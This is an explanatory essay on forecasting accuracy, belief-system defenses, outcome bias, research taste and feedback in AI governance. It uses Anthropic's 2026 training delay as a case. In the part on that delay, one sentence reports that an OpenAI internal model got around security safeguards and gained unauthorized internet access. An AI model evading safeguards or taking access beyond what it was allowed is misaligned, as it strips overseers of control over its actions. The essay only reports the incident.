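An adviser's poor record of predicting events is a good reason to discount their forecasts of votes and rulings. It is probably also a reason to discount their confidence about a policy's effects, since someone who says "90%" too freely about votes may do the same about effects. The record is weaker evidence about how well they rank two drafts, because errors that affect both drafts equally cancel out. To measure how closely these abilities are related, researchers would have to score the same advisers on ordinary events and on the results of policy trials.

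Until someone does that, a good record on events can't replace evidence about policy choices, and the trials are a reason to be cautious about any one adviser's ranking. A legislator choosing between two audit drafts could ask ten informed people to estimate separately what each draft would do, and average their answers. In Otis's trials, averaging ten estimates would have raised the chance of picking the better policy from about two in three to four in five.

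## Judging whether a policy decision was good

Whichever audit draft the legislator picks, people will argue later about whether it was the right choice. An adviser whose prediction failed may find reasons why it didn't really fail. Critics may make the opposite mistake and blame a sensible decision for a bad result that was caused by luck.

### How experts explain failed forecasts

Tetlock uses the term "belief-system defense" for an argument that lets an expert keep a theory after its forecast has failed. He studied these defenses among professional observers of world politics in two papers published in 1998 and 1999. The experts had made forecasts, often about five years ahead, on subjects such as the survival of the Soviet Union, white rule in South Africa and the unity of Canada. According to Caplan's *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, those who said they were at least 80% certain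 were right only 45% of the time.

When the outcomes were known, Tetlock asked the experts how they explained them. The table illustrates four of the defenses he recorded.

| Defense | Example |
|---|---|
| Almost right | The 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev could have saved Soviet communism |
| Off on timing | Canada will still break up, but later than predicted |
| Conditions not met | Sanctions would have worked if every country had enforced them |
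| The right mistake | Overestimating the Soviet threat was safer than underestimating it |

Some experts said politics was too unpredictable for a failed forecast to matter. Caplan asks why, in that case, they had given such high probabilities.

Experts who had been wrong used the defenses more than those who had been right, and the defenses seem to have helped them stay confident. Those with good reason to be surprised kept "nearly as much confidence" in their understanding of political causes as those with less reason. Experts who had been right very rarely said that they had almost been wrong, even though anyone who predicted the Soviet Union's collapse was lucky if the coup nearly saved it.

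The 1998 paper examined this double standard in two studies. In one, experts rejected claims of historical near misses when the claims threatened a theory they liked. For example, a believer in nuclear deterrence has a reason to deny that the Cuban missile crisis almost led to war. In the other, experts accepted claims of near misses that protected their own failed forecasts. Both tendencies were stronger among people who, like hedgehogs, preferred simple explanations and definite answers. In a later chapter based on the 1999 paper, *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, Tetlock says that such people were also more prone to overconfidence and to holding on to their beliefs.

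In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that in the 1980s liberals feared President Reagan was pushing the Soviet Union back toward Stalinism, while conservatives thought the Soviet system could not change. Neither side expected reforms as radical as Gorbachev's, but almost everyone felt events had proved them right. Conservatives, for example, said American pressure had forced the Soviets to change.

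Tetlock also measured how far experts changed their minds. Before the outcome was known, he asked how likely it would be if their own view was right and if a rival view was right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, then gives the change they should make. Suppose an expert is 70% sure of a theory that gives an event an 80% chance, while the only rival theory gives it 30%. The event doesn't happen, which was 20% likely on the expert's theory and 70% likely on the rival one:

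New confidence = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.40

So the expert's confidence should fall from 70% to 40%. Collins reports that foxes surprised by a result made about 59% of the change they should have, while hedgehogs made about 19%. In this example, a typical fox would end up at about 52% and a typical hedgehog at about 64%. In some of Tetlock's exercises, hedgehogs became more confident in a theory after it had failed.

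### When a defense is fair

Forecasters are sometimes right to say that a failed prediction nearly came true. In 1995, Quebec voters rejected sovereignty by 50.6% to 49.4%, so anyone who had predicted a "yes" vote could fairly claim to have come close. The claim that Canada nearly broke up is weaker, because a "yes" vote would have led to difficult negotiations that might have failed.

Tetlock and Belkin, in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, propose criteria for judging claims about what might have happened. A good claim specifies exactly what would have been different, changes as little of known history as possible, fits well-supported theories and statistics, and implies something that people can check against other evidence. A "yes" in Quebec's 1995 independence referendum would have required a small change to history, since fewer than 30,000 of more than 4.5 million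 voters had to switch sides. For the 1991 coup to save the Soviet Union, the plotters had to take power and then hold the country together. If they had a 30% chance of taking power and, having done so, a 50% chance of holding the country together, their chance of doing both was 15%.

A near miss is also a better excuse for a cautious forecaster than for a confident one. Someone who gave the Soviet Union a 20% chance of surviving could reasonably mention the coup. The coup doesn't help someone who said 90%, because it shows only that survival was possible, not that it was very likely.

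A forecaster whose prediction failed can fairly say that the timing was off if they said beforehand that the event might come later and are willing to set a new deadline. They can fairly say that the conditions were not met if they stated those conditions beforehand and other people can confirm that they did not hold. For example, an adviser who predicted that audits would reduce incidents can't fairly add afterwards that the auditors had to be good.

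The "right mistake" defense can justify an action but not a bad forecast. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a disaster costing $20 million. An official who cares only about the average cost should take the precaution whenever the chance of disaster is above 5%. At 10%, the official is right to act, even though no disaster would have occurred nine times out of ten. But an adviser should say 10%, since inflating the estimate to 60% would mislead an official who has to compare several dangers.

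### Outcome bias and hindsight

Outcome bias is the mistake of judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what people could know when they made it. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 in five studies of undergraduates. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His doctor decided to go ahead.

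The students rated the decision to operate higher when they read that the patient had survived than when he had died, though the doctor had faced the same risk. If the longer life expectancy applied to survivors, the operation offered an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years in both versions, compared with 10 without it.

The same bias affected ratings of the decision-maker's competence and students' willingness to let that person decide for them. Students who were asked said they should ignore the outcome, but it influenced them anyway. When the decision was a gamble for money, students also rated it higher if the rejected option had turned out badly. Critics of a policy usually can't make that comparison because they don't know how the rejected option would have turned out.

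Results can still be evidence about the quality of a decision. Baron and Hershey made sure their students knew they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. Outsiders judging a government seldom have that much information, and a bad result may be the first sign that officials ignored a warning. A critic should then check whether there was one, since a careful decision can also turn out badly.

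Knowing the outcome also distorts people's idea of how predictable it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. He told some groups how it had ended, with a different ending for each, and then asked everyone how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

| Outcome | Readers not told the ending | Readers told this was the ending |
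|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |

Readers in a second experiment also overestimated the probability of the reported outcome, although Fischhoff had asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

People misremember their own forecasts in a similar way. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to predict what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later recalled their predictions, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they thought had happened. Collins says many of Tetlock's experts made the same error, though foxes were less prone to it. An expert who misremembers a failed forecast as a good one doesn't need a belief-system defense to explain the failure.

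Fischhoff found that warning people about hindsight bias did little to reduce it. He and Paul Slovic found that asking people to explain how a different result could have happened helped somewhat. Writing forecasts down is more reliable, because nobody has to remember what they predicted.

### Accountability for process or results

Outcome bias is one reason to judge officials on how they gathered evidence and compared options. Another is that people who have to answer for results may become defensive. In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw gave additional money to invest to people whose earlier investment had done badly. Those who expected to be judged on how they decided put less of it into the failing investment than those who expected to be judged on results. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found in 1996 that people made better probability judgments when they had to justify their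 procedure, but not when they had to answer for the outcome.

Process accountability may also help people learn from a lucky success. In *Accountability and Close-Call Counterfactuals*, Markman and Tetlock compared people who were accountable for their decision process with people accountable only for results. The first group's reactions differed more between clear and narrow wins, and between clear and narrow losses. An official who notices that a policy barely succeeded has a reason to fix it.

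Critics of process accountability worry that officials will follow approved steps without caring whether they work. The best evidence for judging people on results comes from a ten-month forecasting tournament that Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues reported in 2017. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be held accountable for their accuracy, for using recommended methods, or for both. Forecasters in the accuracy group were more accurate than those in the methods group, and the gap grew over time. But the methods group was better at sharing knowledge that made other people more accurate. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than the methods group and shared knowledge better than the accuracy group.

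These findings may conflict less than they seem to. The tournament scored people on many questions, so luck partly averaged out and participants could learn which methods worked. An official who makes one large decision every few years gets far fewer results and waits longer for them. It is probably fairer to judge such an official by how they made the decision. Results become more useful when there is a record of many decisions.

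Judging only the latest result can also push an organization back and forth between two mistakes. If intelligence agencies share data widely, analysts can connect clues more easily, but a single security breach exposes more secrets. Critics blame the agencies for sharing too little after a missed attack and too much after a leak, though either failure could follow from a reasonable compromise.

### The delay in training Anthropic's next model

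On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced a decision that people could misjudge in all these ways. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wants to use the time to improve security and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

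*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a much smaller effect estimated by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low.

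One reason for the difference is that other research continues. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes Amodei as saying that smaller-scale work will make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expects this wait to matter more if the practice continues, postponing the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks.

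The two-to-three-day estimate does not measure the delay's main stated aims of better security and alignment. It is more relevant to the aim of Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which was to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. That essay argued that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, according to *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). A few days is very little by that standard. But Anthropic is also taking other steps, such as moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, so a critic shouldn't expect the training delay to provide the whole year.

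For a fair verdict in 2028, somebody would have to write down at least the following now, before the results are known:

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Aims | The security and alignment standards that the next model must meet before training starts, and how much slower progress would count as a benefit |
| Probabilities | The chance of meeting each standard by January with and without the delay, and the chance that a rival takes the lead because of it |
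| Alternatives | Training on schedule while moving the same staff to safety work, a longer delay, or a limit on the computing power used for AI research |
| Signs of failure | Training starts although a standard is unmet, the improvements were already due by November, or a less careful rival gains an important lead |

The "without the delay" forecasts need to describe what Anthropic would otherwise have done. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay set Anthropic back less than it appears to have, and probably changed less too. Anthropic's earlier training schedule could help answer this, but it may be confidential, as the details of its security surely are. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with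 embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of employees, who could keep a sealed copy of the record.

The most dramatic results will be poor evidence about the decision. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that thieves have a 10% chance of stealing the new model by the end of 2028 if training starts on time, and an 8% chance if it starts late. Someone who thinks it equally likely that the delay lowers the risk to 8% and that it leaves the risk at 10% should update as follows:

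- No theft: 0.92 / (0.92 + 0.90) ≈ 51% confidence that the delay helped
- Theft: 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.10) ≈ 44%

Two years without a theft would therefore be almost no evidence that the delay worked, and a theft would be only weak evidence that it didn't. An evaluator's finding in January about whether the security improvements were ready, and whether they depended on the delay, would be more informative.

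The decision is also harder to judge because Anthropic made it before anything went wrong. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, contrasts it with a delay at OpenAI in September, after one of its internal models got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access. A similar incident at Anthropic in 2027 may make the danger seem obvious in hindsight and six weeks seem far too short, while a year without one may make the same six weeks seem unnecessary. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but that is no better a guide to whether the model will be safer.

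People may still disagree about a decision even when the record is complete. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks of AI very small, and considers a halt to development "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland's group thinks reducing the risks that far would take many years of slowdown, and wants to pause AI research as soon as possible while seeking an agreement with China. The group could accept that the six weeks met every aim Anthropic set and still think the company should have chosen a much longer delay. The record should therefore include what supporters and critics each expect from the alternative they prefer.

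## Technical research taste and how accurate it is

Technical AI researchers also rely on research taste to make decisions before they know the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says people still have an advantage over AI in taste, such as in choosing which problems matter and which results to trust. But the tests of researchers' taste are much shorter than Tetlock's study of political experts, and each covers only part of the skill.

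### The parts of research taste

Researchers disagree about how much the term covers. Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, defines taste as roughly the ability to choose good problems, while Nanda includes every open-ended decision in a project. These definitions cover at least three abilities, which need different tests:

| Ability | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems | Spending a year on how to detect lies told by AI systems | Compare the year's results with what another problem would have produced |
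| Predicting which method will work | Guessing which of two training methods will make a model lie less | Try both methods |
| Recognizing important results | Noticing a paper that others will build on | See whether researchers use it later |

Predictions about which of two methods will work better are the easiest to score, because a researcher can try both. Choosing a research problem is more like choosing a policy, since nobody sees what the rejected option would have produced.

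Properly testing an idea can take months, so Olah suggests a quicker substitute, asking a respected mentor to rate a list of ideas from 1 to 10, though the mentor may be wrong. The AI researcher Christian Szegedy replied that most of his own research errors came from listening to respected mentors, and that people had dismissed most of his best work at first. Olah sees some truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since we hear less from researchers who ignored their mentors and failed.

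### Agreement about research proposals

The most direct test of taste in AI safety compares researchers' opinions with one another. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents 92 pairs of research proposals and asks which one an experienced safety researcher preferred. Other experienced researchers would give the same answer an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model tested, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time.

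To build the test, Baig and colleagues had an AI model write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The table shows how often researchers from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals for the same prompt was better.

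| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Overall, the researchers agreed about half the time, as expected by chance, and discussion didn't change that. Agreement was clearly above chance only among strongly confident researchers after discussion, who account for 65 of the 353 comparisons in the last column. The 77% is higher still because the test includes only pairs where a strongly confident researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart. So experienced researchers often agree when one of them sees a big difference, but the 77% doesn't describe a typical choice between two proposals.

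Agreement also doesn't show that the researchers were right, because the test records which proposal they preferred without checking which would have led to better research. Exactly one of two researchers is right when they disagree about a pair, but both may be right or both wrong when they agree. If they agree on 77% of pairs, their average accuracy could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. All ten researchers came from two organizations in the same field, so they may share some mistaken assumptions.

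Baig and colleagues analyzed recordings of the discussions to find out why the participating researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work. An experiment could settle many of these disagreements. In another 21%, they gave different weight to a proposal's importance, novelty and practicality, which is closer to a disagreement about values. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

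### Agreement about finished papers

Reviewers of a finished paper can see the results as well as the idea, but they also disagree a lot. The organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tested this in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, compare the results:

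| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

If the 2021 committees had accepted the same share of papers at random, each would have rejected about 77% of the papers the other accepted. The real reviewers did better, but a new set of reviewers would still have rejected half of the accepted papers. The 23.0% disagreement rate counts 118 withdrawn papers as agreements. Excluding them raises the rate to 26.6%.

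Reviewers had particular trouble agreeing on the best papers. In 2021 one committee chose 29 papers for a talk or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have put about one paper on both. The committees also considered how many people a paper would interest, so they weren't judging quality alone.

According to Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, these are the only two direct measurements of how often a second committee would decide differently. Huang also estimated this rate for 2017 to 2025, using public scores from ICLR, another large conference. The estimates were between 20% and 25%, with no reliable sign that decisions had become more or less consistent. The statistical model behind these estimates somewhat understated disagreement when Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment.

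In a survey at NeurIPS 2021, authors overestimated their papers' chances of acceptance. Their median estimate was about 70%, but the conference accepted only about 26% of papers. Someone who gave every paper a 70% chance would have a Brier score of 0.39, worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%. But when an author had one paper accepted and another rejected, the author had ranked the accepted one higher about two-thirds of the time, more often than the half expected by chance. About a third of the time, co-authors disagreed about which of their joint papers was better.

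### Review scores and later citations

To test whether reviewers could recognize important work, Cortes and Lawrence counted citations to the papers submitted in 2014 (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations seven years later was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than strong ones.

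The scores could still have been useful despite the low correlation for accepted papers. Most of those papers had high scores, and a relationship is harder to find when one measure varies little. Reviewers' answers to a separate question about whether a paper might have a major impact did predict citations among accepted papers, though weakly (0.16). The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews (0.25), which Cortes and Lawrence suspect reflects how clearly the papers were written.

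Citations are an imperfect measure of importance, because people may cite a paper for its fame or convenience, but citations at least come from outside the review process. *TastyBench*, a test of AI models' research taste, similarly avoids relying on expert ratings by using the speed at which papers gain citations.

*Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) interprets the 2014 results more favorably, concluding that peer review was noticeably better than random but had a lot of room for improvement. Both interpretations fit the data, since reviewers had some ability to tell good papers from bad, but their scores were of little use in predicting which accepted papers would be influential.

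### Predicting which idea will work

The test most like Tetlock's asks researchers to predict the results of experiments. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of ideas from published papers and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems). They recruited 25 experts in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes per pair.

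The experts' majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, about the same as guessing. Two other figures look more encouraging, but neither is good evidence that the experts could predict the results:

- The best expert on each topic was right 60% of the time. But Wen and colleagues chose the best experts after seeing the results, and there were only about nine pairs per topic. If five people tossed coins for nine pairs, the luckiest would get about 69% right on average.
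- Individual experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time. But each expert's own vote counts toward the majority, so five people tossing coins would agree with it about 69% of the time. The experts' extra agreement is probably real, but the majority was right only about half the time, so they shared wrong expectations about as often as right ones.

With so few pairs, the true accuracy of the majority vote could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%, so the experts may have some skill that the test was too small to detect. They also compared only ideas from published papers, so the test, like the one with campaign messages, can't measure how well they reject hopeless ideas.

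The results of the experiments were partly predictable. Wen and colleagues trained an AI model on 6,000 earlier comparisons and let it search for related papers. It was right on 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs, and on 64% of the 45 pairs the experts judged. Without this training, leading AI models did no better than chance. Tetlock's statistical models likewise captured patterns that political experts had missed. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains much smaller models for a similar task.

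In Otis's study of policy trials, individual experts ranked pairs of policies correctly 65% of the time. That was a different task, and some of the policies worked in very different ways, which probably made them easier to compare. Still, these results are no reason to assume that AI researchers choose methods better than policy experts choose policies.

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned research ideas that experts had already rated. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote short papers about the results. Reviewers then scored the finished projects out of 10 without knowing whether an expert or the AI had written the idea.

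| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The experts who rated the ideas beforehand expected the AI's ideas to be more effective than the human ones, but the AI's ideas scored lower afterwards. That difference could be chance when each idea counts once, but the AI ideas' scores also fell much more than the human ideas' scores, which is unlikely to be chance. The experts seem to have overrated ideas that looked good on paper.

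An idea's earlier and later scores were only weakly correlated in most cases. Noise must explain some of that weakness, because the later scores were opinions too. At NeurIPS 2021, the average scores that two committees gave the same finished papers had a correlation of only about 0.59. If the later scores in this study were equally noisy, even perfect predictions of every project's true quality would have had a correlation with them of only about 0.77, the square root of 0.59.

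### Researchers' next steps compared with an AI model's

Taste also includes small decisions, such as which experiment to run next. Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions with AI models' suggestions, using work sessions from January to March 2026. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour before returning to a productive path. Anthropic showed Claude models only the work up to that point and had them suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. The judge preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases, and those of the best model of April 2026 in 64%.

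Anthropic says the comparison wasn't like for like, because it deliberately chose detours, moments when the researcher could have done better. The figures therefore don't show that the newer model has better taste than Anthropic's researchers. In the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move, reported in a footnote, the models won only about 20% of the time. A model that won 64% of the time on detours and 20% on strong moves would win more than half of all comparisons only if detours made up over two-thirds of the researchers' decisions. Anthropic doesn't say how common detours are.

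The judge may also have been prone to outcome bias. It had information about the detour that the researcher's choice had led to, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so the judge had to guess its result. The comparison is more useful for tracking progress between models, which were all tested on the same 129 moments, than for measuring how good researchers' decisions are.

### When experiments can make up for poor taste

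If testing an idea takes little time or money, a researcher can succeed without being good at predicting which ideas will work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery, in small AI models. For comparison, they collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The human ideas covered seven of the ten behaviors. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours.

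The agents had a big advantage because they could see their scores and try again, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after a test. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts for each behavior. If each attempt had only a 2% chance of beating the best human idea, at least one of 150 independent attempts would beat it about 95% of the time. The scoring was strict. A method got zero if it failed to improve any one of the benchmarks for a behavior, or if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. On three of the seven behaviors, no human idea scored above zero.

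A second experiment is more informative about the value of the researchers' taste. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no noticeable difference. The agents could drop a human idea that wasn't working, and agents in both groups had read the same survey of earlier research, so a good starting point may have had little to add.

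Taste saves more time when each attempt takes longer. Suppose a researcher has ten ideas and only one works. Trying them in random order, the researcher needs 5.5 attempts on average to reach the working idea. If the researcher can tell the working idea from a failing one 65% of the time, each of the nine failures has a 35% chance of coming before it, so the average falls to 1 + 9 × 0.35 ≈ 4.2 attempts. This modest skill saves about four months when an attempt takes three months, the time limit in Si and colleagues' study. It saves about 40 minutes when an attempt takes 30 minutes of training, as it did for the agents.

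The best case for research taste is that it doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful, and experiments can correct many of its mistakes. Experiments help less with choosing problems. In Chen and colleagues' study, people decided which ten behaviors to reduce and how to measure them, and we can't tell from the benchmark scores whether other problems would have mattered more.

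## Feedback in AI governance work and in machine learning research

Experiments can make up for poor research taste only because the results arrive in time to be useful. People who work on AI laws rarely get results that quickly. If Kahneman and Klein are right that reliable intuition requires useful cues and plenty of practice with clear feedback, machine learning researchers should usually learn more from experience than governance advisers.

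| | AI governance | Machine learning research |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a result | Months for a bill, years for a law's effects | Half an hour for a small training run, weeks for a short project |
| Number of tries | Over 1,000 state AI bills a year, but few laws of any one kind | Often dozens or more in a single project |
| Clarity of the result | Clear for votes, disputed for effects | Clear for test scores, disputed for importance |
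| Testing the alternative | Rarely possible | Usually possible for methods, rarely for whole research directions |
| Stability of the lessons | Elections and opponents' tactics change them | Experiments can be repeated, but new models may behave differently |
| Effect of the forecast on the outcome | Often large | None on a training run, sometimes large on a research direction |

### Time and number of tries

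New York's law on frontier AI developers, the RAISE Act, became law in 2025 and takes effect in January 2027, according to the compliance website AI Law Tracker. Illinois enacted its equivalent in July 2026, but the outside audits it requires don't begin until 2028, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*. So someone who helped write the Illinois audit clause will wait about a year and a half before any auditor has to apply it. The projects in Si, Hashimoto and Yang's study took an average of 103 hours, so a full-time researcher could finish about 30 like them during the wait.

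Some predictions about AI policy are never tested. Colorado's legislators cut back their 2024 AI law before it took effect, so nobody will find out whether the original text would have driven companies out of the state. People on both sides of that question can go on thinking they were right.

State bills give people plenty of practice at predicting what will pass. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) counts fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023 and 1,561 in the first months of 2026. CAID, which tracks state AI laws, counts more than 108 AI-related bills since 2021 in Colorado alone. The results aren't always quick. Most states' sessions run for two years, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, and a bill that stalls in the first year may be revived in the second.

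These bills differ in what they cover and whom they regulate. Of the 144 that became law in 2025, 67 dealt with deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and similar misuses of AI, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Another 27 imposed no requirements, and 22 applied only to governments' own use of AI. The other 28 set specific requirements for private companies that develop or use AI, and only two of those were frontier safety laws. Illinois has since added a third.

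Three laws are too few to learn from. Someone who picks the better of two policies 65% of the time, as individual experts did in Otis's trials, needs about 70 separate results for even a three-in-four chance of a record clearly better than guessing. A person with only a few results also can't tell a useful cue from a lucky one. A machine learning researcher can get 70 results from half-hour training runs in 35 hours on one computer.

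### Clear results and fair comparisons

Committee votes are on the public record, but people can argue for years about whether a law did any good. 80,000 Hours warns readers considering US government jobs that they may never be sure whether a policy they helped enact was beneficial.

Machine learning researchers usually get feedback as a test score, although that can mislead them too. Suppose a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point because each run starts from different random settings. A new method that is only as good as the old one will still beat it by a point or more in about 24% of single comparisons. If the researcher runs each method five times and compares the averages, that falls to about 6%. A careless researcher can therefore draw false conclusions very quickly, but a few more runs make this much less likely.

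Governance advisers don't have this remedy. Illinois can't pass its law five times with the audit clause and five times without it, and other states differ from Illinois in too many ways to be a fair comparison.

### Rules that change

Lessons about politics can go out of date before anyone has much chance to use them. In 2025, only California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots, and both were under Democratic control. An adviser might have concluded that Republican legislatures weren't interested. By July 2026, according to Brennen, eight states under full Republican control had passed such laws or similar ones, compared with six under full Democratic control. A federal order in December 2025 may have contributed, because it threatened other state AI laws but exempted those on child safety. Companies also change their positions. Engine reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois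 bill after opposing similar ones.

The best way to approach officials has also changed. Leicht argues in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that there is now much less demand for neutral experts who explain what AI is. Many policymakers now have their own opinions, so giving advice has become more like ordinary lobbying. An adviser who learned the job in 2023 may have habits that no longer work.

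Opponents make this worse. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, point out that flooding Congress with phone calls was once a good way to show public support, but became nearly useless when everyone did it. Most machine learning researchers don't have to worry about an opponent who studies their method and finds a way to defeat it, though those who work on defenses against hackers do. What researchers learn can still stop applying, for example when a training method that helped small models does nothing for larger ones.

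### Forecasts that affect the outcome

The result of a training run doesn't depend on what the researcher expects, but a political forecast can help bring about what it predicts. If an adviser tells a legislator that a bill has no chance, the legislator may not introduce it, and the adviser will seem to have been right.

*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes a forecast that nearly went untested. García Martínez, who wrote it, works for ControlAI, an advocacy group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence for the foreseeable future. In 2024 the group showed British members of Parliament and their staff a campaign statement that mentioned the risk of extinction from AI, and they said nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. García Martínez admits to having half believed them. If the group had removed the word, nobody would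 have tested the forecast, and it would have looked like good advice. By February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had supported the statement.

García Martínez now asks how many people a piece of feedback comes from, and requires much more evidence to change a core message than a minor one. This is sensible when the feedback is a handful of opinions. But Tetlock's hedgehogs also stayed attached to failed theories because they required more evidence to give up their favorite ideas, and one success doesn't show whether this standard will help or mislead next time.

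Research directions are more like politics in this respect. If a famous researcher calls a direction promising, talented people may join it and produce good results that they might also have produced on another topic.

### What each job gives people a chance to learn

The quality of the feedback varies more between tasks than between the two jobs.

| Job | Task | When a result arrives | What remains unclear |
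|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Explaining a risk to an official | Minutes to weeks | Whether the official will act |
| Governance | Predicting whether a committee will approve a bill | Weeks to months | Very little |
| Governance | Anticipating what a regulator will ask companies | Months | Whether the questions reduce any risk |
| Governance | Predicting a law's effects | Years | What would have happened without the law |
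| Governance | Reducing the risk of a catastrophe | Perhaps never | Nearly everything |
| Research | Raising a test score | Hours to days | Whether the test measures the right thing |
| Research | Choosing a research direction | Years | What another direction would have produced |
| Research | Making future AI systems safe | Perhaps only once they are in use | Whether good behavior in tests will last |

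Explaining a risk is the governance task with the fastest feedback. García Martínez compares it to tennis, which people learn by playing rather than by reading about it. After enough meetings, an adviser begins to sense when a listener has lost interest and which examples work. After one parliamentarian interrupted an explanation to ask what a single lawmaker could do, García Martínez began bringing up practical steps earlier in meetings. ControlAI says that it improves its briefing every week in response to such reactions. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, an account of meetings in Washington in 2023, similarly reports that many staffers asked for draft legislation, which suggests that they wanted a text to work on as well as an explanation.

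Predicting committee votes comes closest to meeting both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, for much the same reasons that state bills suit a statistical rule. An adviser who follows one legislature closely could become good at predicting its votes within a few sessions, provided the legislature's politics don't change too much.

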